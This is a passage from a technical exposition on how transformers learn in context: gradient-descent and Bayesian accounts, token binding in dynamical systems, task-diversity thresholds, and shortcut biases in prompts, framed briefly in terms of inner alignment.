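In all three tasks, every sequence has its own $W$, so the model cannot recall it from training, just as it could not recall the changing rules in the regression prompts. When von Oswald and colleagues gave every sequence the same $W$ as a control, the learning algorithm did not appear. A single linear attention layer then did far better than one gradient step could, presumably because it had memorized the matrix, and its weights were messier and harder to interpret. This fits the argument by Hubinger and colleagues that building an optimizer is useful only when a model faces many different situations.

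In an earlier version of the paper, von Oswald, Niklasson and colleagues hypothesized that transformers perform so well because their architecture is biased towards mesa-optimization. There may be such a bias, but in the control, where the data didn't require an optimizer, the same architecture didn't learn one.

These sequences are very different from text. In *How do Transformers Perform In-Context Autoregressive Learning?*, Sander, Giryes and colleagues (2024) looked for a connection by taking five-token stretches of *Moby-Dick*, converting the tokens to vectors with GPT-2, and fitting a separate linear rule to each stretch. When they shuffled the tokens, the fit failed for four times as many stretches. This is weak evidence, because a linear rule can fit nearly any five tokens when each has 1,280 numbers, and the failures seem to come mostly from stretches where the same token appears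 twice with a different token after it each time.

### Token binding turns a sequence into training pairs

Suppose the state has two numbers and $W$ is a quarter turn. The sequence might begin (1, 0), (0, 1), (−1, 0). These three states contain two input-answer pairs, because (1, 0) leads to (0, 1) and (0, 1) leads to (−1, 0). The two pairs determine $W$, and applying $W$ to the last state gives the next one, (0, −1).

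In general, the in-context objective at position $t$ is

$$L_t(\Phi)=\sum_{t'=1}^{t-1}\tfrac12\lVert s_{t'+1}-\Phi s_{t'}\rVert^2$$

where $\Phi$ is the estimate of $W$. This is the squared error from the regression experiments again, except that each state now serves twice, once as the answer to the state before it and once as the input for the state after it. The objective also grows during the sequence. At position 50 it contains 49 pairs, and the model has to solve a slightly different problem at every position.

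A linear attention layer can take a gradient step on this loss by the same construction as before, but only if each token holds both $s_t$ and $s_{t-1}$. In the raw sequence, each token holds only one state, so the theory predicts that an early layer will copy each state into the next token, a step called token binding.

Trained transformers do this. In a seven-layer softmax model, the first layer's attention heads attend almost entirely to the current position and the one before it, whatever the states are. A linear probe (a linear model trained to predict a quantity from the network's internal vectors) can recover state 49 almost perfectly from the first layer's output at position 50. Its error rises quickly for states further back, which aren't needed to minimize the loss.

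Predicting a system takes more past observations when some of its variables are hidden. A single photograph of a pendulum, for example, doesn't show which way it is swinging, but two photographs do. With 5 visible numbers and 15 hidden ones, at least three consecutive observations are needed to determine the state. The trained models bind more tokens in this task, and the probe recovers observations from four steps back with low error. *A Mechanistic Analysis of Transformers for Dynamical Systems* (2025) similarly reports that attention in partly observed systems combines past measurements into an internal state that compensates for the missing variables.

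In the nonlinear task, the early feed-forward layers learn features that resemble the output of the generator's neural network. Only $W$ changes from sequence to sequence, so the transformer's weights can store the nonlinear part, and the forward pass only has to solve a linear problem. The in-context objective is then the squared error of a linear model on those features.

The pairs formed by token binding are the terms of the loss, so the first layer largely determines what the later layers will optimize. In most of the regression experiments, the researchers chose how to pair the tokens, but here the model learned the pairing during training.

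### Preconditioning, then a gradient step

One gradient step fits $W$ only crudely, and stacking steps works less well here than it did for regression, because a transformer that predicts the next element cannot attend to later positions. When the second layer at position 50 uses the remaining error at position 10, that error comes from a fit to only the first ten states. This makes the algorithm biased, and von Oswald and colleagues expect it to be slower than ordinary gradient descent with the same number of steps.

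They therefore constructed a different algorithm for deep networks. Its target is ridge regression, which is least squares with a penalty on large weights. The ridge prediction for the next state is

$$\hat s_{t+1}=\Big(\sum_{t'<t}s_{t'+1}s_{t'}^{\top}\Big)\Big(\sum_{t'<t}s_{t'}s_{t'}^{\top}+\tfrac1\lambda I\Big)^{-1}s_t$$

where $1/\lambda$ sets the strength of the penalty. Without the inverse in the middle, this is just one gradient step from zero. The inverse acts as a preconditioner. If the earlier layers can multiply $s_t$ by that inverse, a single gradient step in the last layer gives the full ridge answer.

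Attention can't invert a matrix directly, but it can approximate the inverse one term at a time. For a number $a$ between 0 and 2,

$$\frac1a=1+(1-a)+(1-a)^2+\dots$$

With $a=0.5$, the running total goes 1, 1.5, 1.75, approaching 2. The same series works for matrices of suitable size, and each new term requires one multiplication by $\sum s_{t'}s_{t'}^{\top}$, which a linear attention layer can perform. The paper's version adds tuned step sizes and a momentum term to speed up convergence. Unlike GD++, which takes a gradient step in every layer, this construction takes its gradient step at the end.

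### What the trained networks contain

The evidence for a single linear layer is about as strong as it was for regression. After training, the layer's loss equals that of one gradient step with the best learning rate and starting weights. The entries in its weight matrices are where the theory predicts, and averaging these matrices with the theoretical weights barely changes the loss. The match held when the researchers replaced the rotations with systems whose state shrinks over time.

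Beyond the basic construction, the layer learns where to start the gradient step as well as how far to go, so its weights include a prior guess about $W$. The weights also contain some faint additional structure. The researchers attribute this to a modified in-context objective that arose during training without anyone choosing it. The modification is small and probably harmless.

Six linear layers are harder to interpret. Their weight matrices consist of blocks that are nearly multiples of the identity matrix, so von Oswald and colleagues replaced each block with a single average value. This left 16 numbers per attention head in each layer instead of 3,200, and the compressed network reached nearly the same loss as the original. So the network runs an algorithm far simpler than its size would suggest. A simple algorithm can still be hard to understand, however, and the researchers concede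 that they could not connect the 16 numbers exactly to their construction.

Instead, they used one probe to predict the next state from each layer's vectors and another to predict the preconditioned input, $s_t$ multiplied by the inverse above. Both probes were more accurate at deeper layers and with longer contexts. The trained network therefore appears to improve its prediction and its conditioning at the same time, which seems closer to GD++ than to a construction that does all its preconditioning first.

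A probe can find information that a network never uses, so this evidence would be weak on its own. The second probe is more convincing than the first because any good predictor will come closer to the next state in its later layers, but few algorithms would compute the preconditioned input. The control networks with a fixed $W$ also strengthen the evidence. The probe for the preconditioned input worked poorly in them and barely improved from layer to layer, so it does not succeed in every network.

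The final comparison used complete transformers, with softmax attention, feed-forward layers and one state per token. As the context got longer, the error of a three-layer model fell almost exactly as the error did after three steps of the theoretical algorithm, and a seven-layer model matched seven steps. The agreement is more impressive because the researchers tuned the algorithm to perform as well as possible, not to imitate the transformer. On the partly hidden and nonlinear tasks, seven steps also described the seven-layer model well, provided the algorithm received the right features.

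But these are only matches between error curves, and the step count is approximate. If the first layer uses its attention to bind tokens, a seven-layer model has six attention layers left for seven steps. As with the dispute over Newton's method, the evidence for a family of algorithms is stronger than the evidence for a particular one.

Two findings count against a popular rival explanation, that these transformers rely on induction heads. An induction head is a two-layer circuit that finds earlier tokens similar to the current one and predicts whatever followed them. Its first layer binds tokens together just as a model-fitting transformer does, but its second layer retrieves a match instead of fitting a model. Retrieval needs sharply peaked softmax weights, yet when von Oswald and colleagues replaced individual softmax layers with linear ones trained to imitate them, every layer except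 the first behaved almost identically for states with many dimensions. They also showed that retrieval predicts these sequences less accurately as the number of dimensions grows, even with a proportionally longer context, while regularized least squares loses little accuracy.

*Decomposing Prediction Mechanisms for In-Context Recall* (2025) provides separate evidence for the least-squares account. After about 62 million training examples, its transformer predicted the early states of unfamiliar linear systems with errors that closely matched those of a least-squares predictor. The errors approached that level gradually, whereas the model's ability to recall a system it had seen earlier in the context emerged suddenly.

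### The wrong pairs on a new task

von Oswald and colleagues then gave the trained models a task they had never seen. They took a seven-layer transformer that had only ever predicted dynamical systems and gave it regression examples in the order $x_1, y_1, x_2, y_2$ and so on. Each answer $y_i$ was $Wx_i$, with an orthogonal $W$ as in training, but the inputs were now independent of one another.

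The model's error fell as it saw more examples, so it could reuse its learning algorithm on a new kind of problem. It did worse than ordinary regression, though, because its first layer pairs every element with the next one (token binding). This correctly pairs $x_1$ with $y_1$, but it also pairs $y_1$ with the unrelated $x_2$. A prompt with $n$ examples contains $n$ true pairs and $n-1$ false ones.

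Take $n=3$ and the rule $y=-x$, which is the one-dimensional version of a reflection. With inputs 1, 2 and −2, the prompt is 1, −1, 2, −2, −2, 2. The model forms five pairs:

| Pair | Status | Input × target | Input squared |
|---|---|---|---|
| $(x_1,y_1)=(1,-1)$ | true | −1 | 1 |
| $(y_1,x_2)=(-1,2)$ | false | −2 | 1 |
| $(x_2,y_2)=(2,-2)$ | true | −4 | 4 |
| $(y_2,x_3)=(-2,-2)$ | false | 4 | 4 |
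| $(x_3,y_3)=(-2,2)$ | true | −4 | 4 |

Least squares divides the total of the third column by the total of the fourth. The three true pairs give −9/9, or −1, which is the correct rule. All five pairs give −7/14, or −0.5. For a new input of 4, a model that fits all five would predict −2 instead of −4. (The new input would also form a false pair of its own with $y_3$, which this calculation leaves out.)

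In a long prompt, an exact least-squares fit to all the pairs settles at about half the correct rule, even with different numbers, and further examples don't improve it. Since the inputs are independent and average zero, the products from the false pairs tend to cancel out, but the squares from those pairs still add to the denominator. An orthogonal rule makes the answers as large as the inputs, so the false pairs roughly double the denominator.

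To confirm the diagnosis, the researchers ran ordinary least squares on the same mixture of true and false pairs. Its error curve resembled the transformer's, including a brief rise before the error fell. Large language models sometimes show this early rise too, and false pairing is one possible cause. As a partial remedy, the researchers placed a separator token between examples, so that no answer directly preceded the next input, and tuned only that token's vector. This improved performance considerably, and a tuned prefix of 20 tokens helped further with the first few examples.

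This is a small case of an in-context objective that fits training and is wrong elsewhere. In the training sequences, every element is the input for the next one, so a rule that pairs all neighbours and a rule that pairs only inputs with their answers would have the same loss. The red doors made the maze agent's objective ambiguous in much the same way. The two rules give different results on the regression prompt, where the model still uses the skill it learned but applies it to the wrong pairs. We can identify the layer responsible, count the false pairs and estimate how large the error will be, which is impossible for most failures of large models.

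It is a weak example of a proxy goal, however. The maze agent chooses actions that take it to red things, while the transformer only makes predictions, and nothing in the experiment suggests that it would act to keep its in-context loss low. Its objective also lasts for only a single prompt. The regression format never came up in training, so training did not favour the wrong pairing over the right one for a reason like the one in the 2019 paper, where a proxy can be favoured because it takes less computation.

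It is also reasonable to call the failure a mistaken assumption rather than a mistaken goal. If a sequence comes from a linear dynamical system, a regularized least-squares fit to neighbouring states is the best available inference. A statistician who wrongly assumed this about a list of inputs and answers would make the same error while caring only about accuracy, but would probably notice eventually that every second prediction was hopeless. The trained network keeps pairing neighbours however long the prompt gets, because the first layer's attention depends on position, not on the evidence in the prompt.

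Unfamiliar dynamics alone don't cause this failure. *Test-Time Forecasting* (Lai, Bao and colleagues, 2026) started from the same next-step loss and showed that gradient descent on it amounts to repeating one linear attention layer. The researchers built forecasting models that loop through such a layer, trained them to predict one step ahead, and tested them on harder systems than those in training. More loops gave better forecasts. On a driven oscillator outside the training range, the forecast got stuck in one part of the motion with one loop but reproduced the full chaotic pattern with 32. Although the system was new, each state still led to the next, so the pairs were still correct.

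### When training provably yields a gradient step

The experiments don't show whether training to predict the next element reliably finds a gradient step or did so only on these data. Sander and colleagues showed that one gradient step is the best a single linear layer can do on sequences of the form $s_{t+1}=Ws_t$, provided its tokens already hold neighbouring states. They had to assume that the weights keep a simple diagonal structure, and they didn't show that training finds this solution.

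Zheng, Huang and colleagues (2024) analysed the training process itself in *On Mesa-Optimization in Autoregressively Trained Transformers*. They also used one linear layer and tokens with neighbouring states built in. They assumed that $W$ multiplies each coordinate by its own complex number of magnitude 1, so each coordinate rotates without growing or shrinking. Training starts from diagonal weights and proceeds in infinitely small steps.

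The outcome of training depends on the distribution of each sequence's first state. Training converges to exactly one step of gradient descent from zero on the in-context loss if two conditions hold. First, every product of powers of up to four different coordinates of the first state must average to zero whenever at least one coordinate appears only once. Second, a few higher averages must be finite. Independent coordinates with mean zero, such as those with the usual Gaussian (bell curve) distribution, satisfy the first condition. That condition keeps the gradients of all off-diagonal weights at zero, so the weights retain the simple structure throughout training.

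Even then, the gradient step may predict badly. With Gaussian starting states, the layer's prediction averages only one fifth of the correct value, however long the sequence. To see where the fifth comes from, consider one coordinate that starts at $x$. In a long sequence its average squared size stays at $x^2$, so one gradient step multiplies the correct prediction by $cx^2$, where $c$ is the learned step size. Training chooses the $c$ that minimizes the squared error:

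$$c=\frac{\mathbb E[x^4]}{\mathbb E[x^6]}=\frac{3\sigma^4}{15\sigma^6}=\frac{1}{5\sigma^2}$$

where $\sigma^2$ is the variance of the starting values. Since $x^2$ averages $\sigma^2$, the factor $cx^2$ averages 1/5.

With $\sigma=1$, a coordinate that starts at 1 gets a prediction five times too small, and one that starts at 3 gets a prediction 1.8 times too large. Squared error gives most weight to the sequences with large values, so training picks a small step that suits them. (By the same measure the layer is less hopeless than the figure of one fifth suggests, because it still removes 60% of the squared error that a prediction of zero would leave.)

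In regression with independent Gaussian inputs, one gradient step is enough as the prompt grows, because the average squared input approaches the same value in every prompt. In these sequences, that average depends on the starting state, and a fixed step size can't adjust to it. Zheng and colleagues show that one step recovers the sequence only under a much stricter condition, which common distributions don't meet. It is met, for example, when the first state has a single nonzero coordinate of fixed size.

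The main result fails when the first condition does not hold. Zheng and colleagues studied sequences that always start with every coordinate equal to 1, as in the analysis by Sander and colleagues. When they held the off-diagonal weights fixed, training again produced a layer that performs one gradient step. They proved that without this restriction, the trained layer does not perform plain gradient descent on the in-context loss. In simulations, it seemed to perform a preconditioned gradient step instead, so its algorithm is probably still similar to plain gradient descent.

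Changing the token format can make a much bigger difference. When Sander and colleagues gave a layer raw states instead of neighbouring pairs, the best solution was a geometric formula. For rotations in a plane by an angle $\theta$, it amounts to

$$s_{t+1}=2\cos\theta\;s_t-s_{t-1}$$

and the layer can get $\cos\theta$ from the dot product of the last two states. For the quarter turn, $\cos\theta$ is 0, so the state after (1, 0) and (0, 1) is minus the first of them, (−1, 0). This layer learns the system from its context and predicts perfectly without reducing an error over the earlier states. The setting is very tidy, with no noise and matrices that all share the same axes, and a formula that relies on two states would do badly if those states were noisy. But it is a clear warning that good in-context prediction doesn't by itself imply in-context optimization.

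*In-Context Learning of Linear Dynamical Systems with Transformers* (2025) proves that a single linear attention layer still has some error on noisy linear systems even with unlimited context. *Optimality and NP-Hardness of Transformers in Learning Markovian Dynamical Functions* (2025) finds a related limit for Markov chains, in which the next state depends at random on the current one. More layers should help, but they don't always behave like more gradient steps. In experiments by Sander and colleagues, linear networks with more than three layers did orders of magnitude worse than the same number of gradient steps, while complete transformers did better than those steps. The deep linear networks of von Oswald and colleagues did better than Sander's, perhaps because they had four attention heads per layer instead of one.

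### Correlated examples

Much of the theory of in-context regression assumes that the examples in a prompt are independent. Examples in a sequence rarely are, since neighbouring words or states tend to resemble each other. In *Sequential Correlations Change In-Context Learning*, Letey, Lu and colleagues (2026) worked out how such correlations affect a linear attention layer that learns regression.

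If the inputs are correlated with each other but the query is independent of them, a prompt with $\ell$ examples is worth only as much as a shorter prompt with independent ones:

$$\ell_{\text{eff}}=\frac{1+\rho}{k_2+\rho}\,\ell$$

Here $\rho$ is the variance of the noise in the answers, and $k_2$ is the sum of an input's squared correlations with every input in the prompt, including itself, averaged over all the inputs. It equals 1 when the inputs are independent. If $k_2$ is 2 and there is no noise, 100 examples are worth 50 independent ones. With a noise variance of 1, they are worth about 67, because repeated measurements of similar inputs still help average out the noise.

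Correlation between the query and the context, by contrast, lowers the error. The gain was modest for linear attention and much larger for softmax attention, probably because softmax can give extra weight to the examples most relevant to the query. In next-element prediction, the query is the latest state, so it usually depends on the states before it. Linear attention may therefore be a poorer guide to softmax models on sequences than it was on independent examples, even though the two behaved so similarly in the later layers of the models von Oswald and colleagues trained.

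Letey and colleagues assume in their formula that correlations fade over a distance that is short relative to the prompt, and their simulations depart from the theory when correlations last longer. A rotation with little noise preserves information about its starting state for a long time, so the formula probably doesn't cover the dynamical systems in the main experiments.

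## What the training data build into the learned algorithm

A trained attention layer takes gradient steps of a size that suits its training inputs, and a transformer trained on dynamical systems pairs neighbouring elements even in prompts where nearly half of the pairs are meaningless. In both cases, the network learned an assumption about its inputs along with its algorithm. We should expect this because training favours the procedure that predicts best on average over the training prompts. Zhang and colleagues note that, unlike least squares, which a statistician chooses, an in-context learner's algorithm is itself the solution to an optimization problem over a distribution of prompts. A different distribution may therefore produce a different algorithm.

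### Inferring the task from the prompt

An account older than the gradient descent one holds that the model doesn't learn a new rule from the prompt, but works out which of its training tasks it faces. Xie, Liang and colleagues (2021), in *An Explanation of In-context Learning as Implicit Bayesian Inference*, illustrate it with a prompt that contains "Albert Einstein was German" and "Mahatma Gandhi was Indian", followed by "Marie Curie was". GPT-3 gives "Polish" the highest probability. Biographies on the web tend to go from a name to a nationality and then to an occupation, and a model can predict such text well only if it works out what kind of document it is reading. Xie and colleagues call this hidden property of a document its concept. They argue that a model infers the concept behind a prompt in the same way:

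$$p(\text{output}\mid\text{prompt})=\int p(\text{output}\mid\text{concept},\text{prompt})\;p(\text{concept}\mid\text{prompt})\;d(\text{concept})$$

The second factor is the probability of each concept given the prompt. It starts from a prior, which is how common each concept was in training. As the prompt gains more examples, the probability concentrates on the concept they share. This is Bayesian inference, although the network does not need to compute the integral explicitly.

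Prompts are unlike real documents. A biography rarely moves from "German" to "Mahatma Gandhi", so every join between examples in a prompt is misleading evidence about the concept. Xie and colleagues prove that the model still finds the right concept if each example provides more evidence for it than the joins can provide against it. Suppose an example is typically four times as likely under the right concept as under a rival, and a join can favour the rival by a factor of two at most. The odds of the right concept then at least double with every example, and ten examples multiply them by at least 1,000. If a join could favour the rival by a factor of five, the proof would no longer guarantee that the model finds the right concept.

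The proof also assumes that the model predicts its training text perfectly and that the concept behind the prompt is among those in training. The second assumption limits the theory to selecting a known task, so it doesn't cover learning a new one. In experiments on a small artificial dataset, in-context learning depended on the training documents having hidden concepts, as the theory predicts. It also appeared in LSTMs, an older kind of recurrent network without attention, so the account doesn't depend on the transformer's architecture. But a theory about the data alone can't explain why larger models learned better from prompts even when their training loss was no lower.

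### Where inference and optimization give the same answer

Bayesian inference and gradient descent sound like rival explanations. In linear regression, however, they often lead to the same prediction. If the weights of the training rules come from a Gaussian distribution centred on zero with variance $\tau^2$, and the answers contain Gaussian noise with variance $\sigma^2$, the best Bayesian prediction uses the weights

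$$\hat w=\Big(X^{\top}X+\frac{\sigma^2}{\tau^2}I\Big)^{-1}X^{\top}y$$

This is ridge regression, with a penalty equal to the noise variance $\sigma^2$ divided by the variance of the rules $\tau^2$. For the pairs (1, 2) and (2, 4), the formula gives a weight of $10/(5+\sigma^2/\tau^2)$. Without noise, the weight is 2 and the prediction for 3 is 6. If both variances are 1, the weight falls to 1.67 and the prediction to 5. If the variance of the training rules is 0.2 and the noise variance is still 1, the weight falls to 1 and the prediction to 3, because a steep slope in the data is more likely to be an effect of noise when the rules vary less.

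Gradient descent on the squared error plus this penalty reaches the same weights if it runs long enough. The Bayesian account describes which answer is best given the training data, and gradient descent is one way to compute it, so the two can't be distinguished here by behaviour alone.

*What learning algorithm is in-context learning?*, by Akyürek, Schuurmans and colleagues, tested whether trained transformers give this answer. The researchers varied the noise and the spread of the training rules separately, and compared the transformer's predictions with those of ridge regression at different penalties. In every case, the formula's penalty gave the closest match. Neither the loss nor the architecture included this penalty, so the network must have learned it from the training data.

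The training data influence predictions from short prompts even when there is no noise. With fewer examples than input dimensions, many rules fit the examples perfectly. Suppose a rule has two weights and the only example has the input (1, 1) and the answer 2. The weights (2, 0), (0, 2) and (1, 1) all fit, and for a new input (1, 0) they predict 2, 0 and 1. The convention in least squares is to use the smallest weights, here (1, 1), and the 16-layer transformer's predictions consistently matched this convention. This is probably because the rules it was trained on had weights centred on zero, which makes small weights the best guess.

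The learned algorithm also depends on the size of the network, even when the data are the same. On noiseless data with eight input dimensions, a one-layer transformer came closest to a single gradient step (though not very close), transformers with two to four layers came closest to ridge regression, and those with eight or more matched least squares. A small network apparently learns a procedure that fits within its capacity, which is not always the best one for the training distribution.

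Akyürek and colleagues also probed a trained network. They could recover the sum of each answer times its input at around layer 7, and the fitted weights at around layer 12. We would expect this order if the network computes the weights from the sum. Recovering the weights also suggests that a deep transformer represents the rule itself, which a single linear attention layer never does. However, the probes had to be nonlinear, so the network doesn't store these quantities in the simple form that the theoretical constructions use.

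Bayesian inference and squared-error optimization give different predictions when the data have structure that the squared error ignores. *Bayesian Optimality of In-Context Learning with Selective State Spaces* (Zhang and Xing, 2026) considers measurements whose noise persists from one step to the next. If a bathroom scale reads too high today and will probably do so tomorrow, ten readings provide far less information about a person's weight than ten readings with independent errors. Zhang and Xing prove that a predictor that fits by squared error, as if the noise were independent, makes larger errors than the Bayesian predictor. The ratio of its excess error to the Bayesian predictor's grows without limit as the noise becomes more persistent.

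They conclude that transformers are at a disadvantage to selective state space models, networks that update a running state as they read. That conclusion seems too strong, because their stand-in for a transformer roughly averages the past observations, whereas the transformers that von Oswald and colleagues trained learned which observations to combine before fitting anything. The theorem does show that an algorithm can minimize the squared error on the prompt without predicting as well as possible, and that training rewards only good prediction.

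### How many training tasks it takes to solve a new one

A model trained on only a few rules can do better by recalling them than by regression. Raventós, Paul and colleagues (2023), in *Pretraining task diversity and the emergence of non-Bayesian in-context learning for regression*, measured when a transformer stops relying on recall. They drew a fixed set of $M$ linear rules, each with eight weights, from a Gaussian distribution and used one of them to generate each training sequence, with up to 16 examples and some noise. They then tested the transformer on these rules and on new ones from the same distribution.

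The predictor with the lowest possible training loss is a weighted average of the $M$ known rules:

$$\hat w=\frac{\sum_{i=1}^{M}e^{-E_i/2\sigma^2}\,w^{(i)}}{\sum_{i=1}^{M}e^{-E_i/2\sigma^2}}$$

where $E_i$ is the sum of squared errors of rule $i$ on the examples in the prompt. This is the Bayesian account with each training rule as a concept. For new rules, the best predictor is ridge regression.

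Suppose training contained only the rules $y=x$ and $y=4x$, and the prompt contains our usual pairs from $y=2x$. The total squared error on these pairs is 5 for $y=x$ and 20 for $y=4x$. With the noise variance that Raventós and colleagues used, 0.25, the recall predictor gives $y=x$ about ten trillion times the weight of $y=4x$. It therefore predicts 3 for the input 3, while ridge regression predicts about 5.7. More examples from $y=2x$ would only shift the recall predictor's weight further toward $y=x$, which is the wrong rule.

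With up to about 64 training rules, the transformer behaved like the recall predictor, doing very well on known rules and badly on new ones. With more rules, it became more like ridge regression. The researchers also kept the number of rules fixed and trained on more sequences from each. This extra training made the transformer more like the recall predictor if the number of rules was below a threshold between 16,384 and 32,768, and more like ridge regression, on both known and new rules, if it was above.

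This is surprising because the recall predictor still has the lower training loss. Above the threshold, the transformer did worse than it could have on its own training objective but became better at tasks outside the training set. Raventós and colleagues call this non-Bayesian, although ridge regression is also Bayesian, with a prior that covers all rules instead of the finite set in training. The transformer wasn't just recalling the training rules imprecisely, because it still beat a version of the recall predictor that replaced each known rule with a distribution of similar ones, even when the researchers chose the width of that distribution to perform as well as possible on new rules.

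The threshold roughly doubled each time the task was made harder by doubling the number of input dimensions, while the space of possible rules grows exponentially with that number. A smaller, four-layer transformer switched somewhere between 2,048 and 4,096 rules, and training it four times longer didn't change this. Weight decay, which pushes a network's weights towards zero during training, lowered the threshold but also made predictions worse.

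For the inner alignment problem, the result is mildly encouraging and mildly troubling. The network generalized in the way its designers would want, even though the base objective favoured recall. But it also means that we can't read off a trained network's algorithm from its training loss, even when we know exactly which algorithm minimizes that loss. (The new rules came from the same distribution that had produced the training rules, so "new" has a limited meaning here. In a further experiment, the researchers drew the rules from a Laplace distribution, and the network learned the best predictor for that distribution instead.)

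### Separate circuits for recalling and learning

Raventós and colleagues compared predictions but didn't look for the mechanism. Gibson, Cui and Reddy (2026), in *Distinct mechanisms underlying in-context learning in transformers*, found it in a related task. They trained two-layer transformers on ten-state Markov chains, each with its own table of probabilities for moving from one state to the next, and varied the number of chains in training.

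The network generalized to new chains using an induction head, the circuit described in the previous section. Here the head averages the states that followed each earlier occurrence of the current state, which amounts to counting transitions. The network recalled known chains using a different circuit, which the researchers call a task recognition head. This head turns each pair of neighbouring states into a vector and averages the vectors over the sequence. A later feed-forward layer uses the average, called a task vector, to look up the right table of probabilities.

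To check this, Gibson and colleagues took the task vector from a sequence generated by one chain and inserted it while the network processed a sequence from another. The network then predicted according to the first chain. They also found that the task vectors encode how probable each known chain is, not the chains' transition probabilities. So in this network, an identifiable circuit performs the Bayesian inference over training tasks that Xie and colleagues had proposed for language models.

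Two thresholds determine which circuit the network uses:

| Number of training chains | What happens in training |
|---|---|
| Below about 94 | The network learns to recall the chains and never generalizes |
| About 94 to about 7,000 | It first learns to generalize, then gradually switches to recall |
| Above about 7,000 | It learns to generalize and continues to do so |

The lower threshold depends on whether the network learns the induction head or recall first. The induction head takes about the same time to form regardless of the number of chains, but recall takes longer to learn when there are more. When the researchers slowed the learning of the induction head, the threshold roughly doubled. When they sped up recall by telling the network which chain it was reading, the threshold rose tenfold. The upper threshold seems to depend on capacity, because the network can store and retrieve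 only a limited number of tables. Its value is less certain, since the researchers extrapolated it from how long the switch to recall took. A second method gave about 5,000.

This helps explain the earlier results. More capacity raised the threshold in the small transformers of Raventós and colleagues, as we would expect if storage sets the limit. In the middle range, however, a good test result partway through training may not last, because the network generalizes well for a while and then loses the ability. Its training loss keeps falling, so the loss alone would not reveal the change.

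Neither circuit looks much like gradient descent, since the induction head counts and the task recognition head does a lookup. Counting is enough in this task because there are only ten states and each recurs many times in a sequence. Retrieval works poorly for the continuous, high-dimensional states of the previous section. The type of data, not just its variety, therefore affects whether training produces anything that should be called an optimizer.

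### Examples that fit two rules equally well

With real language, we can't write down the distribution of training tasks, but we can test a model's biases by giving it an ambiguous prompt. *Measuring Inductive Biases of In-Context Learning with Underspecified Demonstrations* (Si, Friedman and colleagues, 2023) did this with two versions of GPT-3. In one prompt, every review labelled 1 was a positive film review and every review labelled 0 was a negative restaurant review, so the label could depend on either the sentiment or the subject. The model's labels for positive restaurant reviews and negative film reviews then showed which rule it followed.

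Each prompt had 16 examples, eight with each label. The test set had 1,200 items on which the two rules disagreed, so the shares of answers that followed each rule add up to 100%. The researchers shuffled the examples and adjusted for known biases in how models choose labels. (*In-Context Learning (and Unlearning) of Length Biases* (2025) lists several such biases, including those towards the most frequent label in the prompt and towards labels near its end.)

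Both models strongly favoured sentiment over alternatives such as the length of the review or its final punctuation mark. On tasks about pairs of sentences, such as whether one implies the other, the original GPT-3 tended to follow shallow features such as shared words, while a version trained to follow instructions tended to follow the meaning. Across all tasks except sentiment, the original model followed the standard rule on 39.5% of test items and the instruction-trained model on 59.1%. This difference probably comes from the instruction training, though the two models also had different pretraining data.

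Si and colleagues then tried to steer the models towards the other rule. They used meaningful words as labels, stated the rule as an instruction, or explained each example's label. In another test, they replaced half of the examples with ones that only the other rule fits. For the instruction-trained model on the task of whether one sentence implies another, the percentage of answers that followed the other rule was as follows:

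| Other rule | No steering | Label words | Instruction | Explanations | Decisive examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Government text or fiction | 28.7 | 95.5 | 70.7 | 76.4 | 66.0 |
| Length of second sentence | 27.3 | 22.8 | 34.1 | 53.8 | 40.1 |
| Negation in second sentence | 34.7 | 33.8 | 63.4 | 43.8 | 35.4 |
| Words in common | 39.2 | 36.0 | 35.4 | 42.3 | 51.9 |

In the negation row, the model followed the negation rule hardly more often with decisive examples than before, even though that rule fits all 16 labels and the standard rule fits only eight. A learner that only minimized its errors on the examples would have switched completely. In Bayesian terms, the model has a very strong prior against the negation rule, or treats the labels as unreliable, or perhaps does not include the rule among its hypotheses.

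Biases like this also appear in numerical tasks. *In-Context Function Learning in Large Language Models* (2026) cites an earlier finding that GPT-3 is biased towards functions that rise steadily and that examples in the prompt can shift this bias.

Tang, Kong and colleagues (2023), in *Large Language Models Can be Lazy Learners*, tested whether a model would pick up a rule that makes no sense. They added a meaningless cue, such as the sentence "This is a shortcut.", to every prompt example with one particular label. The prompt then supported two rules for that label, one based on meaning and one on the cue. They then attached the cue to test items with the opposite label. On one set of film reviews, the accuracy of OPT-13B, an open model with 13 billion weights, fell from 96% to 62%. On another set, with a single common word as the cue, GPT-2 Large fell from 63% to 22%, far below chance.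 When the cue appeared only in the prompt, accuracy changed by less than five points in all but one case, where it rose by 6.4 points, so the cue didn't merely confuse the models.

This conflicts less than it seems to with the strong preference for sentiment that Si and colleagues found. OPT-13B still got most of those film reviews right, so its answers usually followed the meaning there too, and the models were much smaller than GPT-3. Tang and colleagues also report that larger models rely on shortcuts more, but the evidence is uneven. With the sentence as the cue, the largest of the four OPT models lost the most accuracy on three datasets but the least on the fourth, a set of product reviews.

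In prompts with eight examples, a cue that appeared in one example did more damage than a cue that appeared in four. This is hard to fit into either account of in-context learning, because a learner that weighs evidence, whether by Bayesian inference or by least squares, should respond more to four examples than to one.

GPT-3 and OPT are old models, and the exact numbers probably don't carry over to current ones, but researchers are still studying the same problem. *Understanding the Dynamics of Demonstration Conflict in In-Context Learning* (2026) corrupts one example among several good ones, in tasks such as inferring that an unknown operator means addition. The paper suggests that models may represent both the correct rule and the corrupted one, and sometimes fail to settle on the correct one.

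*When Context Misleads* (2026) introduces a test in which following the examples gives the wrong answer. The examples in each prompt all follow an artificial rule, but the final question asks for the true answer. Suppose the examples all give sums that are one too high, and the question is what two plus two really is. A model that answers 5 has learned the rule but applied it where it doesn't belong. Among responses that give either the real or the artificial answer, the test measures the share that give the real one. Si and colleagues worried about models that keep their assumptions despite the examples, while this test penalizes models that give them up too easily, so no fixed strength of prior is right for both.

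### A rule that changes in mid-prompt

Most of the synthetic experiments also build in the assumption that a prompt contains only one rule. Rød, Streit and colleagues (2026), in *When Context Sticks*, tested what happens when a prompt contains two. They trained 12-layer transformers on linear rules and on quadratic rules, in which the answer depends on the squares of the inputs, but never mixed the two within a sequence. Each test prompt contained up to 20 linear examples, then up to 20 quadratic ones, then a quadratic query.

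More linear examples led to larger errors on the query. Quadratic examples reduced the errors, but each additional one helped less than the one before. They helped even less after a long run of linear examples. The same pattern appeared when the quadratic examples came first.

The order of training made a large difference. Models that trained on linear rules first and only on quadratic rules afterwards recovered fastest from a switch to quadratic examples, while models that trained on both kinds in random order recovered least. But the sequentially trained models did much worse when the switch went the other way, which suggests that they had partly forgotten linear rules. Their fast recovery therefore doesn't show that training in sequence makes a model more flexible, because a model that gives little weight to linear rules can easily switch away from them.

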